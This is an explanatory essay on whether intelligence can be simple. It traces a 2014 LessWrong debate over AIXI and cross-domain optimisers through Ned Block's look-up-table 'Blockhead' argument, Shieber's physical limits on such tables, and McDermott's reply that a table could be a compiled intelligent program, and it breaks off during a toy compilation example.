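# Can intelligence be simple? Cross-domain optimisers, look-up tables and the definition of intelligence

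## The dispute and the terms it uses

Under one family of definitions, a system is intelligent if it can bring about outcomes that rank high by some goal in many different kinds of environment, such as a kitchen, a stock exchange or a chessboard. Some writers on artificial intelligence call such a system a cross-domain optimiser. Theorists have specified one in a few lines, assuming unlimited computing power, and some people conclude from this that intelligence itself is simple.

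Critics reply that a look-up table is at least as easy to describe as an optimiser. A look-up table stores input-output pairs, and a system using one retrieves each answer instead of working it out. An enormous imaginary table could hold a suitable reply to anything a person might type in an hour, and most people who consider such a table deny that it thinks. So simplicity does not make a thing intelligent, and the few lines that specify an optimiser may leave out whatever does. Each side suspects the other of changing the meaning of "simple" or "intelligent" to rescue its theory. An argument on an internet forum in 2014 contains nearly all of these moves in a few hundred words.

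### The exchange of 2014

On 7 April 2014 Stuart Armstrong published a post, *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search*, on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss reasoning and the risks of artificial intelligence. Armstrong warned against choosing a future by unrestricted search, because ranking every possible world by how good it looks to human inspectors would probably select a world optimised for looking good. In the comments, a user called XiXiDu objected that designed programs fail chaotically, rather than by competently pursuing a goal that nobody gave them. A commenter whom others in the thread call eli_sennesh disagreed, arguing that researchers will first discover the mathematically simplest general agents, whose equations contain no term for peace, freedom or happiness. The chief example was AIXI, an optimal agent that Marcus Hutter defined in one equation. XiXiDu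 replied that he would also be inclined to worry if he believed that anything as simple as AIXI could lead to practical general AI, but he did not believe it.

Whether intelligence is simple mattered to these people because, if a short formula captures it, building dangerous machines may only require engineering. Otherwise, we can infer little from the formula about any machine that people will build.

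The argument about definitions began when somebody asked in *So, why MIRI’s claims aren’t accepted by the mainstream, then?* why most computer scientists did not share the views of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI. Eli_sennesh argued that most computer scientists had never heard of Hutter's work and reasonably assumed that all minds must be complicated and messy, because every mind they knew of was. According to Eli_sennesh, they had no way of knowing that the theory of intelligence is "quite simple" and that the hard part is fitting it inside a finite computer.

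A critic, whose name is missing from the copied thread, objected that although defining intelligence as cross-domain optimisation may be convenient in some contexts, this does not mean intelligence is nothing more. Eli_sennesh proposed dropping the word "intelligence" and asked whether the critic would agree that, given unlimited computing power, a cross-domain optimisation algorithm is simple.

The critic disagreed, for two reasons. First, a program with unlimited computing power can instantly try every possible solution, which is simple but "not very meaningful". Second, a difficulty in the proposal was hidden in the cost function, the rule that scores each state of the world by how good or bad it is. A rule that works for chess does not work for cooking, so an optimiser for many domains needs a rule that covers them all, and such a rule looks far from simple. The critic added that one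 can build very simple optimisers, but they will not be very intelligent.

Eli_sennesh answered that AIXI needs no scoring rule of its own. At each step it receives an observation and a numerical reward through the same input channel, and it learns to predict both. The critic asked where the reward comes from, and Eli_sennesh replied that a human operator supplies it. The critic found this funny and said that handing the hard parts to somebody else does not solve them.

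eli_sennesh lost patience and said the critic should have admitted from the start to believing that cross-domain optimisers cannot be simple, and to planning to "just change what I mean by 'simple'" when shown how AIXI works. The critic denied this, saying that such algorithms can be simple, but "when they are simple they can hardly be described as intelligent". The critic rejected the idea that intelligence is nothing but a cross-domain optimiser with a lot of computing power. A commenter who took the critic's side wrote that "GLUTs" (giant look-up tables) are simple too, yet most people think them unintelligent, and everyone thinks the interesting ones cannot exist in our universe. The commenter considered it a bad habit to say that intelligence "is" something when one means that it is so according to a theory that nobody can realise.

 

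The accusation about "simple" oversimplifies the exchange. The critic rejected the plainer statement but granted that one can build simple optimisers, and said so again at the end. The critic's argument was mainly about the word "intelligent". The two were also partly addressing different questions about the reward. eli_sennesh could fairly leave the source of the reward out of the algorithm, just as nobody adds the length of a list to the length of the program that sorts it. The critic's complaint is stronger against a working machine meant to do something in particular, because someone must then supply the reward, and in this case that person has a human brain.

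### Two claims

The dispute involved two claims. The existence claim is that some intelligent system has a short specification, which one example would prove. The sufficiency claim is that any cross-domain optimiser with a short specification is intelligent once it has enough computing power. If a powerful optimiser with a short specification were plainly unintelligent, it would refute the sufficiency claim but not the existence claim.

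Eli_sennesh's plainer statement, that a cross-domain optimisation algorithm is simple, makes neither claim. It implies the existence claim only if at least one such algorithm is intelligent, which the critic doubted. The critic made two denials, one much stronger than the other. The weaker is that intelligence is more than optimisation, which the critic could establish by finding something else that intelligence requires. The stronger is that optimisers can hardly be intelligent when they are simple. This rules out every simple optimiser, and the critic offered no argument that general.

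The comparison with look-up tables bears on either claim only if the table is also an optimiser, because everyone already accepts that some simple things are unintelligent. A table can be an optimiser because it can store another system's policy, which is the complete rule for what the system does next given everything it has observed so far. If a system runs for a limited number of steps and can make only a limited number of different observations, its policy fits in a table with one row for each possible history. (For a system that acts partly at random, each row holds probabilities.) The table then acts as the original system would in every environment, and achieves just as much. If the original is a cross-domain optimiser by the standard of results, so is the table.

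Look-up tables quickly become too large to build. If a system makes one of two possible observations at each step, its table needs 2 + 4 + 8 + … + 2ⁿ rows for a life of n steps, or 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 2 in total. That is 2,046 rows for ten steps and about 2.5 × 10³⁰ for a hundred, which is still a very short life. This growth is the reason for the remark that interesting tables cannot exist in our universe. But AIXI cannot run on any real computer either, so someone who dismisses the table because nobody could build it has to explain why AIXI may still serve as evidence.

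### Two senses of "intelligent"

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block distinguishes two senses of "intelligent". The first compares amounts of an ability, as when people say that one person is more intelligent than another. Block is concerned with the second, "something like the possession of thought or reason", which a slow student has and a thermostat presumably does not.

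Block uses this second sense to state psychologism, the thesis that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal processing that produces it. If psychologism is true, two systems could match in everything they do and would do in other circumstances, yet one could be fully intelligent and the other not intelligent at all. Block's example of the unintelligent system is a table of conversations. Psychologism rules out some kinds of processing, but it does not require an intelligent being to work as humans do. Block imagines Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and make films we enjoy, but whose psychological mechanisms are very unlike ours. He says that calling them unintelligent for that reason would be "crude human chauvinism".

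One proposed measure of intelligence, in the sense of an amount of ability, is optimisation power. If a random choice would do at least as well with probability p, the optimisation power is −log₂ p bits. For example, if a lock has 1,024 equally likely combinations, a random choice has a one in 1,024 chance of opening it, so someone who works out the combination and opens the lock at the first attempt scores 10 bits. Because the measure depends only on results, two systems with the same policy in the same environments must get the same score, whatever goes on inside them.

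If intelligence is measured by results, a table that copies an optimiser is exactly as intelligent as the optimiser, and psychologism is false by definition, whereas Block's sense leaves the question open. The critic of 2014 used both senses without noting the difference, saying first that simple optimisers would not be "very" intelligent, which is a matter of degree, and later that one could hardly describe them as intelligent, which sounds like a judgement about whether they think at all. AIXI might do very well when measured by results and still not be intelligent in Block's sense.

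Block complicates the notion of ability by distinguishing a disposition from a capacity. A disposition is roughly a list of conditionals of the form "given this input, the system produces that output". A policy is such a list. A capacity also depends on the system's internal states, so a paralysed person, or one who sees no advantage in answering, can keep the capacity to answer intelligently without showing it. Poor results therefore do not prove a lack of intelligence in either sense. Look-up tables raise the harder question of whether excellent results prove its presence.

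### Four senses of "simple"

"Simple" is worse, because it has at least four meanings here, and even a basic object can be simple in one sense but not in another. Three objects illustrate this: a program that computes the first million decimal digits of pi, a printed list of those digits in which a reader can look up any digit by its position, and a list of a million digits produced by throwing a ten-sided die.

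A system is simple to state if a few lines can describe its mechanism, whatever data the mechanism uses. Its size as built is the storage that it takes up with all its data. Its running cost is the time, memory or number of trials that it needs to produce its answers. The remaining measure, Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that produces a given object x on a fixed universal computer U, a machine that can run any program:

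K(x) = min { length of p : U(p) = x }

Choosing a different universal computer changes the values by at most a fixed amount that does not depend on x. Measured in an ordinary programming language, the three objects compare as follows.

| | Program for pi | Printed digits of pi | Digits from a die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism to state | a short arithmetical recipe | find the digit at position n | find the digit at position n |
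| Size as built | under 1 kilobyte | about 415 kilobytes | about 415 kilobytes |
| Kolmogorov complexity | under 1 kilobyte | under 1 kilobyte | almost certainly about 415 kilobytes |
| Cost of the millionth digit | many millions of steps | one retrieval | one retrieval |

The figure of 415 kilobytes assumes that the digits are packed tightly, at log₂ 10, or about 3.32, bits each. The printed digits of pi take up that much space but have low Kolmogorov complexity, because the short program produces them all. There is almost certainly no such program for the die's digits. Fewer than 2ᵏ programs are shorter than k bits, and each produces at most one string, so fewer than one in a million of the possible strings can come from a program more than 20 bits shorter than the packed string.

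The two look-up tables have the same mechanism and size and take the same amount of computation to run, but they differ enormously in Kolmogorov complexity. Calling a look-up table simple therefore says very little unless one specifies the sense of "simple" and what the table contains. The small amount of computation needed to look up the printed digits can also mislead, since somebody had to compute them before they were printed.

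Apart from simplicity, the program and the printout differ in whether they can give digit 1,000,001. The program can if one number in its code is increased, but the printout has no entry for that digit. Generalisation is correct performance on inputs for which no answer was stored or shown beforehand, and it is the usual reason for thinking that a system has more than a list of answers. A table that covers every possible input cannot be tested for generalisation, because every answer is already stored.

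Once the four senses of "simple" are separated, the people in the 2014 thread contradict one another less than they thought. Eli_sennesh meant that AIXI is simple to state, and ignored the computation needed to run it by assuming unlimited computing power. The critic accepted that AIXI is simple to state but thought the computation was too important to ignore. The giant look-up table is simple to state but enormous when built, and its Kolmogorov complexity depends on where its entries came from. Another commenter under *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* called efficiency a crucial part of the definition of intelligence, which makes the amount of computation part of the meaning of "intelligent" rather than "simple".

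One commenter in the same thread made a sharper attack on statements that ignore how much computing power a program needs. The commenter offered to write a short program for resurrecting everyone who ever died, which would loop over every possible brain, represented as a program, and run each for long enough. It needs too much computing power, but so does AIXI, and nobody would conclude that raising the dead just takes more engineering. This is a fair warning about exhaustive search, but the parallel to AIXI has a gap. The loop would run the right brains among an astronomical number of wrong ones, and it has no test to identify them. Eli_sennesh made a related point in reply, that nobody knows what information is needed to restore a dead person. An exhaustive search is short to state only when the test for success is also short. AIXI has such a test in the reward that arrives through its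 input channel, so the critic's question about who supplies the reward was a better objection than the joke about the dead.

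## Ned Block's table of conversations

The commenter who brought up giant look-up tables in 2014 assumed that most people think them unintelligent. Claude Shannon and John McCarthy had already pointed out in 1956 that a machine with a stored response to every possible input would meet Alan Turing's standard for thinking, although it "does not reflect our usual intuitive concept of thinking". The computer scientist Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, believes this was the first sketch of the argument. Block worked it out in detail in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981).

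### The definition that Block attacks

In 1950 Turing proposed a game as a standard for intelligence. A judge exchanges typed messages with a machine in one room and a person in another for a fixed time, such as an hour, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. If we defined intelligence as passing this test, the test could never be wrong. A machine that failed because of a blown fuse would be unintelligent, and one that passed by luck would be intelligent.

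Behaviourists, who hold that having a mind is a matter of how one behaves or would behave, can improve the definition by requiring a disposition to pass, so that neither a lucky pass nor a single failure proves anything. But the definition still depends on the judge. An expert might fail a truly intelligent machine because its style is machine-like, while other people are easy to fool. Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA imitates a psychiatrist by looking for key words and returning stock questions, so that a remark about your father brings up a question about your father. One version takes 200 lines of code. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private, and at a contest in Boston in 1991 five of ten judges classified a variant of it as human. In *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*, Block admits that he was a referee at the contest and failed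 to enforce the rule against tricky questions.

Block therefore removes the judge and supposes that behaviourists can say, in purely behavioural terms, what makes a series of replies "sensible". He doubts that they can, but he wants to show that their definition fails even if they do. Under this definition, intelligence, or at least conversational intelligence, is the disposition to reply sensibly to any sequence of verbal inputs, including those that the other party could have typed but didn't.

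### From disposition to capacity

Philosophers already had three well-known objections to behaviourism. Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach noticed that a desire does not produce behaviour by itself. People who want an ice cream will not take the one you offer if they think it is a tube of axle grease. Behaviourists therefore cannot define the desire without mentioning beliefs, which are also mental states. Hilary Putnam imagined people who feel pain but never show it, and one can also imagine perfect pretenders who show pain but feel none. Finally, a paralysed person can be in pain without being disposed to do anything about it.

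Block accepts these objections as refutations of behaviourism about pain and desire. Applied to the definition of intelligence, they show that a being can be intelligent without any disposition to reply sensibly, but not that a being could reply sensibly to everything and still lack intelligence. Someone who feels no pain can pretend to feel it, but pretending to be intelligent, perfectly and on every subject, would seem to require intelligence.

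Block then repairs the behaviourist definition by replacing "disposition" with "capacity". This removes the counterexamples of intelligent beings that are paralysed or playing dumb, because they keep their capacity to reply sensibly. A strict behaviourist might object that a capacity depends on internal states, but this does not matter to Block, who means to refute even this more generous version. He calls it the neo-Turing Test conception, and it defines intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of verbal inputs. To refute it, he needs an example of something that has this whole capacity but no intelligence.

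### Building the machine

A string of sentences is typable if a human typist could type it in an hour or less. A keyboard has a limited number of keys and people type at a limited speed, so the number of typable strings is finite, though enormous. Most are gibberish, but they include every possible one-hour typed conversation, with both parties' lines written out.

A large and clever team with a very large grant now goes through the strings and keeps only those in which the second party's lines make sense as replies. The first party may type anything. Block is generous about what makes sense: if the first line is a request to hear some nonsense, nonsense is a sensible reply. He calls the strings that survive the sensible strings. To make them convincing, the team answers as one particular person would, and Block suggests his Aunt Bertha, whose nephew has sat her down at a teletype to answer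 silly questions. (She need not know this morning's news. The team could equally well imitate a Robinson Crusoe who has heard nothing for twenty-five years.)

The machine stores the sensible strings on tape. When the judge types sentence A, the machine finds all the strings that begin with A, picks one at random, and types that string's second sentence, B. When the judge types C, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, B and C in that order, picks one, and types its fourth sentence. It continues like this until the hour is over.

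In a second version, the team arranges its work as a tree. The top level contains every opening the judge could type, and the team writes exactly one reply under each. The next level contains every remark the judge could make after each of those replies, again with one reply to each, and so on down. A conversation is a path from the top of the tree to the bottom. This version uses much less tape, because conversations that start the same way share a single copy of their beginning.

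Suppose the judge opens by asking whether Aunt Bertha ever kept a pet. The machine finds the question among the openings and types the reply stored beneath it, that she had a tortoise called Gladstone for thirty years. The judge asks how old he was at the end, if he was ten when she got him, and the machine follows the branch for that question and types "Forty". Somebody on the team did the sum when writing that branch, so the machine doesn't have to add ten to thirty. If the judge had typed "eleven", the machine would have followed a neighbouring branch, where the reply is forty-one. Now the judge types "And what did he eat?", and the machine replies that it was mostly lettuce. The same question occurs in a vast number of other places in the tree, including one beneath a conversation about Bertha's late husband, where it needs a different answer. The machine never has to work out who "he"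 is, because each copy of the question comes after a particular conversation, and its reply was written to fit that conversation.

The tree is a look-up table that stores a policy for an hour of typing. Block argues that the same method works for everything else a person does. If Martians' eyes sent the brain a series of dot pictures, with every cell either black or white, there would be a finite number of possible pictures of a given size, and so a finite number of sequences of them in a given time. Human senses may be less coarse, but Block thinks that one could round off their signals finely enough to make no difference to the brain or to behaviour. The team could then list every sequence of stimuli and store a movement for each. Philosophers call a robot that runs on such a table Blockhead.

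### The intelligence of a toaster

The machine is intelligent by the neo-Turing Test conception, since it can reply sensibly for an hour to anything anyone types. Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If he is right, the capacity to reply sensibly is not sufficient for intelligence, and psychologism is true.

The verdict rests on an intuition that not everyone shares. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, it is "not obvious" that Blockhead lacks intelligence. Blockhead may process information inefficiently, but it does process information, and this, together with its behaviour, might justify attributing some level of intelligence to it. But the processing consists of matching what the judge typed against a list, which a word processor's search box also does. Nearly all of the case for Blockhead's intelligence must then come from its behaviour,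 and the dispute is about whether behaviour is enough.

Block has no theory of intelligence to back up his verdict. He says that the machine lacks the necessary "richness" of information processing, that this may have something to do with applying general principles of learning and problem solving, and that he wishes he could say more. In his defence, he argues that anyone could reject a definition of life that implied paper clips are alive, even without a better definition. That seems right about paper clips, where everybody agrees on the verdict, but it is a little less convincing for Blockhead, where there is less agreement.

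Block argues that the machine does have a capacity for conversation, so the definition can't be saved by denying it. Nobody credits a two-way radio with this capacity, although it also produces sensible replies when an intelligent person is at the other end. But that person has to hear the question, whereas the machine can answer without its programmers, who finished their work before the conversation began and could all be dead by then. The machine therefore fits the definition, and it is a counterexample because the intelligence it passes on, like the radio's, is other people's. Block compares it to an English speaker who has memorised replies in Chinese without understanding them.

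Psychologism is a modest thesis when it rests on this example alone, because the example disqualifies only one kind of processing, the search of a stored list of conversations. Block's Martians could differ from humans as two engineering designs differ. One design might draw inferences directly from English sentences. Another might first translate them into a notation that displays their logical form, which adds a step but allows simpler rules of inference. An intelligent being could have either design.

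That does not rule out every simple optimiser, which is what the 2014 critic needed to do. Other simple mechanisms might have the richness that the table lacks, and without an account of richness it is hard to say in advance which ones.

### Whose intelligence is it?

Block says that the machine's intelligence belongs to its programmers. One could object that the same reasoning applies to any machine, since people write all programs, and that no program would then be intelligent in its own right.

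Block denies that he relies on any such principle. If engineers ever make an intelligent machine, he expects them to do it by building in general ways of learning and solving problems. The machine would then find answers its makers had never considered, and its intelligence would be its own, just as ours is our own even if our parents did a great deal to produce it. When the table outputs a clever pun, however, the credit belongs to a member of the team who had already thought of that pun as a reply to that conversation.

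This is a good answer, but it makes the table's origin seem more important than Block thinks it is. In a footnote he considers a machine of the same kind that arose by cosmic accident, so nobody thought of its puns and its replies do not echo anyone's. Block says it would be just as unintelligent, because its information processing is still of the most elementary sort. If he is right, the borrowed replies explain how such a stupid machine can converse so well, but it is stupid because of how it selects them. However, when he answers the complaint that he is merely giving the word "intelligent" a new meaning, he relies on the echoes more heavily than is consistent with this footnote.

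### A table larger than the universe

George Miller, a psychologist, estimated that there are about 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of twenty words. Block supposes, "utterly arbitrarily" as he says, that 10¹⁵ of them mean something, and that an hour's test takes about 100 sentences. The number of strings is then

(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰

which is far greater than the number of particles in the universe. The tree helps less than one might hope. If the judge types half of the sentences and the team writes one reply to each, only the judge's 50 choices multiply, which still leaves 10⁷⁵⁰ complete paths. Both figures are too low for the machine that Block describes, because the judge is allowed to type nonsense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a calculation by Drew McDermott that puts a table for 50 exchanges at about 10²²²⁷⁸ entries.

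Block replies that the machine only needs to be logically possible. Behaviourists meant to define the concept of intelligence, and such a definition must hold in every possible case, just as "bachelor" excludes married men even in a universe with different laws of physics. One coherent description of an unintelligent machine with the capacity they define as intelligence is therefore enough to refute the definition, even if no one could build the machine.

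Block also suggests that the machine might be physically possible after all. If matter were infinitely divisible, its tapes might fit into a human head. The machine also doesn't have to be perfect, since people misread sentences, get bored and wander off the subject. A hybrid with a fairly small number of trees and a set of tricks like ELIZA's might do as well as most people.

Shieber grants the logical point and attacks the physical one. His calculation rests on the fact that a table doubles in size with every extra bit of information in what the judge may type. English carries about one bit per letter, or five per word, and people speak at about 200 words a minute, which makes β = 16.7 bits a second. A store of S bits can therefore support a test of at most

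T = log₂ S ÷ β

seconds. For S, Shieber takes the largest volume of the universe that could affect a given place and puts one bit in every cell of the smallest size that physics recognises, about 10⁻³⁵ metres across. This comes to fewer than 10¹⁸⁴ bits, which he rounds up to 10²⁰⁰. The logarithm turns this gigantic store into some 670 bits of English, or about 140 words, and so less than a minute of talk. If he had underestimated the store by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰, the table would last for about four minutes.

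In *Calculating the critical Turing Test length*, Shieber (2014) made the estimate stricter. A store the size of the universe would be useless in a short conversation, because signals would take billions of years to cross it. Work on quantum gravity also suggests that the information a region can hold depends on its surface area, which grows more slowly than its volume.

| Assumed store | Longest test |
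|---|---|
| Size of the universe, one bit per smallest cell | 37 seconds |
| Same density, small enough for signals to arrive during the test | 27 seconds |
| Capacity limited by surface area, signals arriving during the test | 18 seconds |
| One mile in radius, 10¹² bits per cubic centimetre | 5.6 seconds |

The surface-area limit holds no matter how finely matter can be divided, so it also rules out the tapes in the human head. Shieber (2014) concludes in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines* that a test short enough for a table to pass is not really a Turing test.

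I think one has to give Shieber this part of the argument, at least for a pure table.

His figures do not apply to Block's hybrid, which would store relatively little and fill the gaps with tricks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise points out that ruling out one kind of mere simulation does not rule out all the others. But a hybrid that could survive a long and hostile conversation would be much less clearly unintelligent than the table, and Block gives no argument that it would be unintelligent.

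### What if people work this way?

Suppose psychologists discovered that humans, Block included, produce their replies by searching stored strings. Would he conclude that humans are not intelligent?

Block is not sure what he would say if humans turned out to work the way his machine does. The word "intelligence" may refer to whatever processing goes on in human heads, as "water" refers to whatever the stuff in lakes turns out to be. If so, he would have to concede that his machine is intelligent too. He compares this to asking atheists what they would say if they turned out to be God. They would have to admit that God existed, but they can grant this "if" and remain atheists. In a footnote, he seems to lean the other way. He proposes that such words carry some minimal description, so that tigers might turn out to be robots but could not turn out to be ideas, and he thinks that searching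 strings falls below the minimum for intelligence. On that view, the discovery would mean that humans had never been intelligent, which is hard to accept just to preserve a definition.

Block is committed to the factual claim that people are not string-searchers. When an imaginary opponent asks how he can be so sure, he finds the question hard to take seriously. If people were string-searchers, someone would long ago have written down both Block's remarks and the opponent's objections, and put the recording in the opponent's brain. He adds that experiments in cognitive psychology, though crude, provide overwhelming evidence against this.

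The table's size, which looked like an objection to Block, gives him a better answer here than either of these. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the physicist Frank Tipler's estimate that a human brain can hold as much as 10¹⁵ bits. By Shieber's formula, that is enough for a table covering about 50 bits of English, or ten words. People can handle more than ten words, so they cannot be retrieving their replies from a complete table.

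### When the hour is up

The machine is also built for conversations of a fixed length. One might object that a fairer test would end at a random moment that the programmers could not know in advance. Block replies that people have a limit too. Few could keep up a conversation for ninety years and none could for five hundred, so a definition that required unlimited conversation would exclude everybody. A large enough table could cover any length that a person can manage.

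This does not fully answer the complaint, because the two conversations end for different reasons. People stop because they die, lose interest or run out of memory. Without those obstacles they could presumably go on forever, in the sense in which linguists such as Noam Chomsky say that we can understand sentences of any length. The table would still stop at its last row, just as the printout of pi has no entry for digit 1,000,001.

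Block concedes the difference "cheerfully". In his later chapter he describes it as a difference in competence, meaning performance under ideal conditions, but he denies that behaviourists are entitled to use it. To describe the idealised person, they would have to separate the mechanisms of language from those of memory and motivation, and then imagine unlimited memory and tireless motivation while leaving the language mechanisms unchanged. This would require a theory of internal mechanisms, which their definition was supposed to avoid.

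Perhaps they could avoid the theory by imagining only that nobody dies of natural causes. Block points out that this may not be enough, because if people cannot erase long-term memories, their memories will eventually fill up and they will stop conversing normally, although they were intelligent for centuries before that. He also describes machines that would keep conversing. If human memory held at most two hundred years of conversation, the programmers might join the machine's strings into loops a thousand years long, and a human would not notice the repetition, though Block is not certain anybody could write such loops. Or the programmers could keep adding new strings during the test, without ever seeing what the judge typed.

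These replies work against behaviourists because behaviourists cannot appeal to internal processing. Anyone who already accepts that internal processing matters can say that the table is unintelligent because it cannot go beyond its stored rows, and that would be a start on the account of richness that Block did not give.

*Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), a reply that reverses Block's title, argues against him that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner processes, makes it unintelligent, and that the example therefore supports a form of behaviourism. It is hard to find behaviour that would show the machine to be unintelligent, because by hypothesis the team has provided a sensible reply to everything that anyone can type within the hour. Its silence afterwards is one candidate, but people also fall silent, and an observer would have to look inside to find out why.

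### A truth about the concept or a law of nature

The force of Block's objection depends largely on what kind of claim the definition is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates several readings of the Turing test. On one, it is logically impossible to pass without being intelligent. On another, passing establishes intelligence only together with other things we know, such as the laws of physics. On a third, passing makes intelligence more probable. A table that could never physically exist refutes the first reading but not the other two.

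Shieber develops the third. A judge can try only a sample of the possible inputs, so a machine might do well by luck. But if it can handle no more than half of all inputs, the chance that it will handle at least three quarters of k inputs chosen at random is below e^(−k/16), which is about 1 in 500 for 100 trials and 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000. A long enough series of tests can therefore establish the general capacity beyond any practical doubt, and the physical limits then rule out a table as its source.

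Block anticipated the reply that his target is a law, not a definition. If it is a law of human psychology, he says, it ought to hold wherever human psychology is the same. The obstacles to building his machine are physical limits on how much can be stored in a given space and how fast signals travel. A world with looser limits could contain both the machine and people exactly like us, and the supposed law would be false there.

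Block has a more interesting argument in a footnote. Suppose that in our universe intelligence and the capacity for sensible conversation always go together. It is hard to believe that this is an ultimate law with no further explanation. More probably, intelligence requires a certain cognitive structure, and creatures with that structure can hold a conversation. In that case, intelligence is the structure, and the capacity is a sign of it. Shieber could then still be right that passing the test is excellent evidence of intelligence, even though intelligence doesn't consist of passing it.

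The reply about the size of the table thus depends on the conceptual reading, apart from Block's speculations about divisible matter and hybrid machines. The example of machines that talk for centuries also depends on it, as does the claim that a table produced by cosmic accident would be unintelligent, if that claim is used as a counterexample. The other replies do not need that reading. If the definition were only a rough empirical rule, it would still be true that the table's puns are Jones's, that people are not string-searchers, and that the idealised speaker is a construct of psychological theory, but these points would no longer refute the definition.

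## A table computed from a working mind

Block's programmers think up every reply, so he credits them with the table's puns. But he briefly allows that they might work out what Aunt Bertha would say from a psychological or physiological theory of her. If the theory were good enough, a computer could apply it, and nobody would have to think of any replies. It would then be less clear whose intelligence the table's replies reflected.

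A table of conversations could arise in at least four ways. People could write each reply. Somebody could record a mind acting out every possible conversation. A computer could calculate the replies by running a model of a mind. Or the right symbols could come together by chance. The four tables might be identical, symbol for symbol, and a machine searching them would then do the same thing with each. Anyone who calls one intelligent and another unintelligent must therefore think intelligence depends partly on a system's history.

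Shieber objected to the size of Block's table, but in a blog post, *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), he grants that parroting memorised answers is no sign of intelligence. In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (2013), the computer scientist McDermott disputes Block's conclusion that the table is not intelligent. He argues that it could be an intelligent program that a compiler has optimised in a way that would make sense only if memory use didn't matter.

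### Three ground rules

McDermott first requires the table to be complete. Suppose the judge says that his name is Pradeep and later asks the program to repeat it. A complete tree needs separate branches for Pradeep, Fred, Michio and every other name he might have given. McDermott forbids the programmer from storing the name in memory and using one branch for all of them. Anyone who found enough shortcuts like this to make the table manageable would have done serious research in artificial intelligence, and we could no longer assume that the resulting program was trivial. He therefore also rules out Block's hybrid of a few trees and a bag of tricks.

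The rule leaves an absurdly large object. Even if the judge may use only 10,000 common words, a few invented ones and a little punctuation, McDermott counts about 10³⁶⁷ possible remarks at each turn. He puts the total for fifty exchanges at about 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰. (Multiplying out his own figure gives more than 10¹⁸⁰⁰⁰, but at this size it hardly matters.)

McDermott's next rule is that nobody may build the table by acting out the conversations. If an actor at the other end of the line pretended to be Aunt Bertha, nobody would say that a machine had passed the test. Instead, 10³⁶⁷ tiny actors could each record an answer to one possible remark before the judge types anything. The machine would play back the recording that fits, and the actors would start on the next turn. They could work two turns ahead, then three, until they had recorded the whole tree before the test began. McDermott sees no step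 in this series at which the judge stops talking to actors, despite the growing delay, so he disqualifies the finished table too.

But Block had already pointed to a boundary between his machine and a two-way radio. While the actors are only a few turns ahead, somebody has to tell them what the judge typed so that they know which branches to extend. Once they have finished the whole tree, they no longer need to know what the judge types. Commenting on LessWrong as NedBlock (2010), he wrote that storing the responses of live, intelligent humans is precisely the idea, and that the result has "the intelligence of a juke-box". McDermott's rule excludes Block's example without showing that it fails. The rule works better as a challenge to produce a table without using anyone's replies, and then to see whether it still looks so stupid.

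To meet the challenge, McDermott needs a third rule: we must not rule out a computer program that models a person, except perhaps for conscious experience. Much of cognitive science assumes that such a program is possible. If it isn't, he says, no program will ever pass the test in the right way, and we don't need an imaginary table to show that.

Block would not accept every such model as intelligent. He describes a computer that works out what your fingers would type by calculating the movements of all the particles in your body. He thinks it would not be intelligent, because when you do philosophy, it only calculates trajectories. If he is right, McDermott's argument cannot start from a model of this kind. A program that reproduced Aunt Bertha's beliefs and how she draws conclusions from them would be a better candidate for intelligence, and the argument needs only one such program.

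### The tree and the clock

McDermott calls Block's tree a strategy tree, because game theorists call a policy without random choices a pure strategy. The machine has exactly one reply at each of its turns, so the judge's remarks alone determine the conversation's position in the tree. The machine can therefore look up its next reply in the table using only the judge's remarks so far.

The table must store timing as well as words. If the judge asks for 347 + 702 and then for 40,803 ÷ 203, Aunt Bertha will take longer over the division, so the judge could detect a machine that answers both at the same speed. McDermott therefore stores timed strings, which specify when the machine must type each character, in milliseconds. The judge's timing is an even worse problem, because a judge could type "Mary had a little lamb" twice, once slowly and once quickly, and ask which was which. To avoid needing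 a row for every rhythm, McDermott assumes that the machine receives each remark all at once. He also notes that the judges mustn't discuss their conversations with each other, since the table would give them all the same answers.

One of McDermott's two arguments against Block is that a machine can have a tree-shaped history without being stupid. A drawing of the tree doesn't show what moves the machine from one position to the next. Any computer that runs for an hour passes through a finite number of states, and a complicated program will almost certainly never repeat one, because the contents of its memory keep changing. The possible hour-long runs of an intelligent program therefore form a tree of the same kind. Even in a tree with 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰ positions, each position needs a label of only a few kilobytes, and that label could be Aunt Bertha's current beliefs, written in a logical notation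 or as the weights of a neural network.

This is correct, but Block specified that his machine finds its next reply by matching strings. To refute him, one has to argue that a machine that works this way is intelligent.

### From a program to a table

A toy program shows how McDermott tries to do this. The program imitates a lamp with one switch. It accepts two inputs, "press" and "ask", and remembers one bit, m, which is 1 when the lamp is on.

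```
m = 0
repeat twice:
    read the input
    if it is "press":  change m to 1 − m, and print "click"
    if it is "ask":    print "on" if m = 1, otherwise print "off"
```

A compiler, a program that translates or rewrites other programs, can turn this one into a table. It begins by writing out the repeated part twice. After the first "read", it adds a separate branch for each possible input. In the "press" branch, m must have been 0, so the compiler can do the subtraction immediately. It keeps the instruction to print "click" and notes that m is now 1. In the "ask" branch, it can settle the test immediately too, and keeps only the instruction to print "off". It then treats the second "read" in the same way inside both branches. Since m has a definite value in every branch, no calculation or test involving m is left at the end. The compiler then flattens the nested branches into a list:

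| Inputs so far | Stored reply |
|---|---|
| press | click |
| ask | off |
| press, press | click |
| press, ask | on |
| ask, press | click |
| ask, ask | off |

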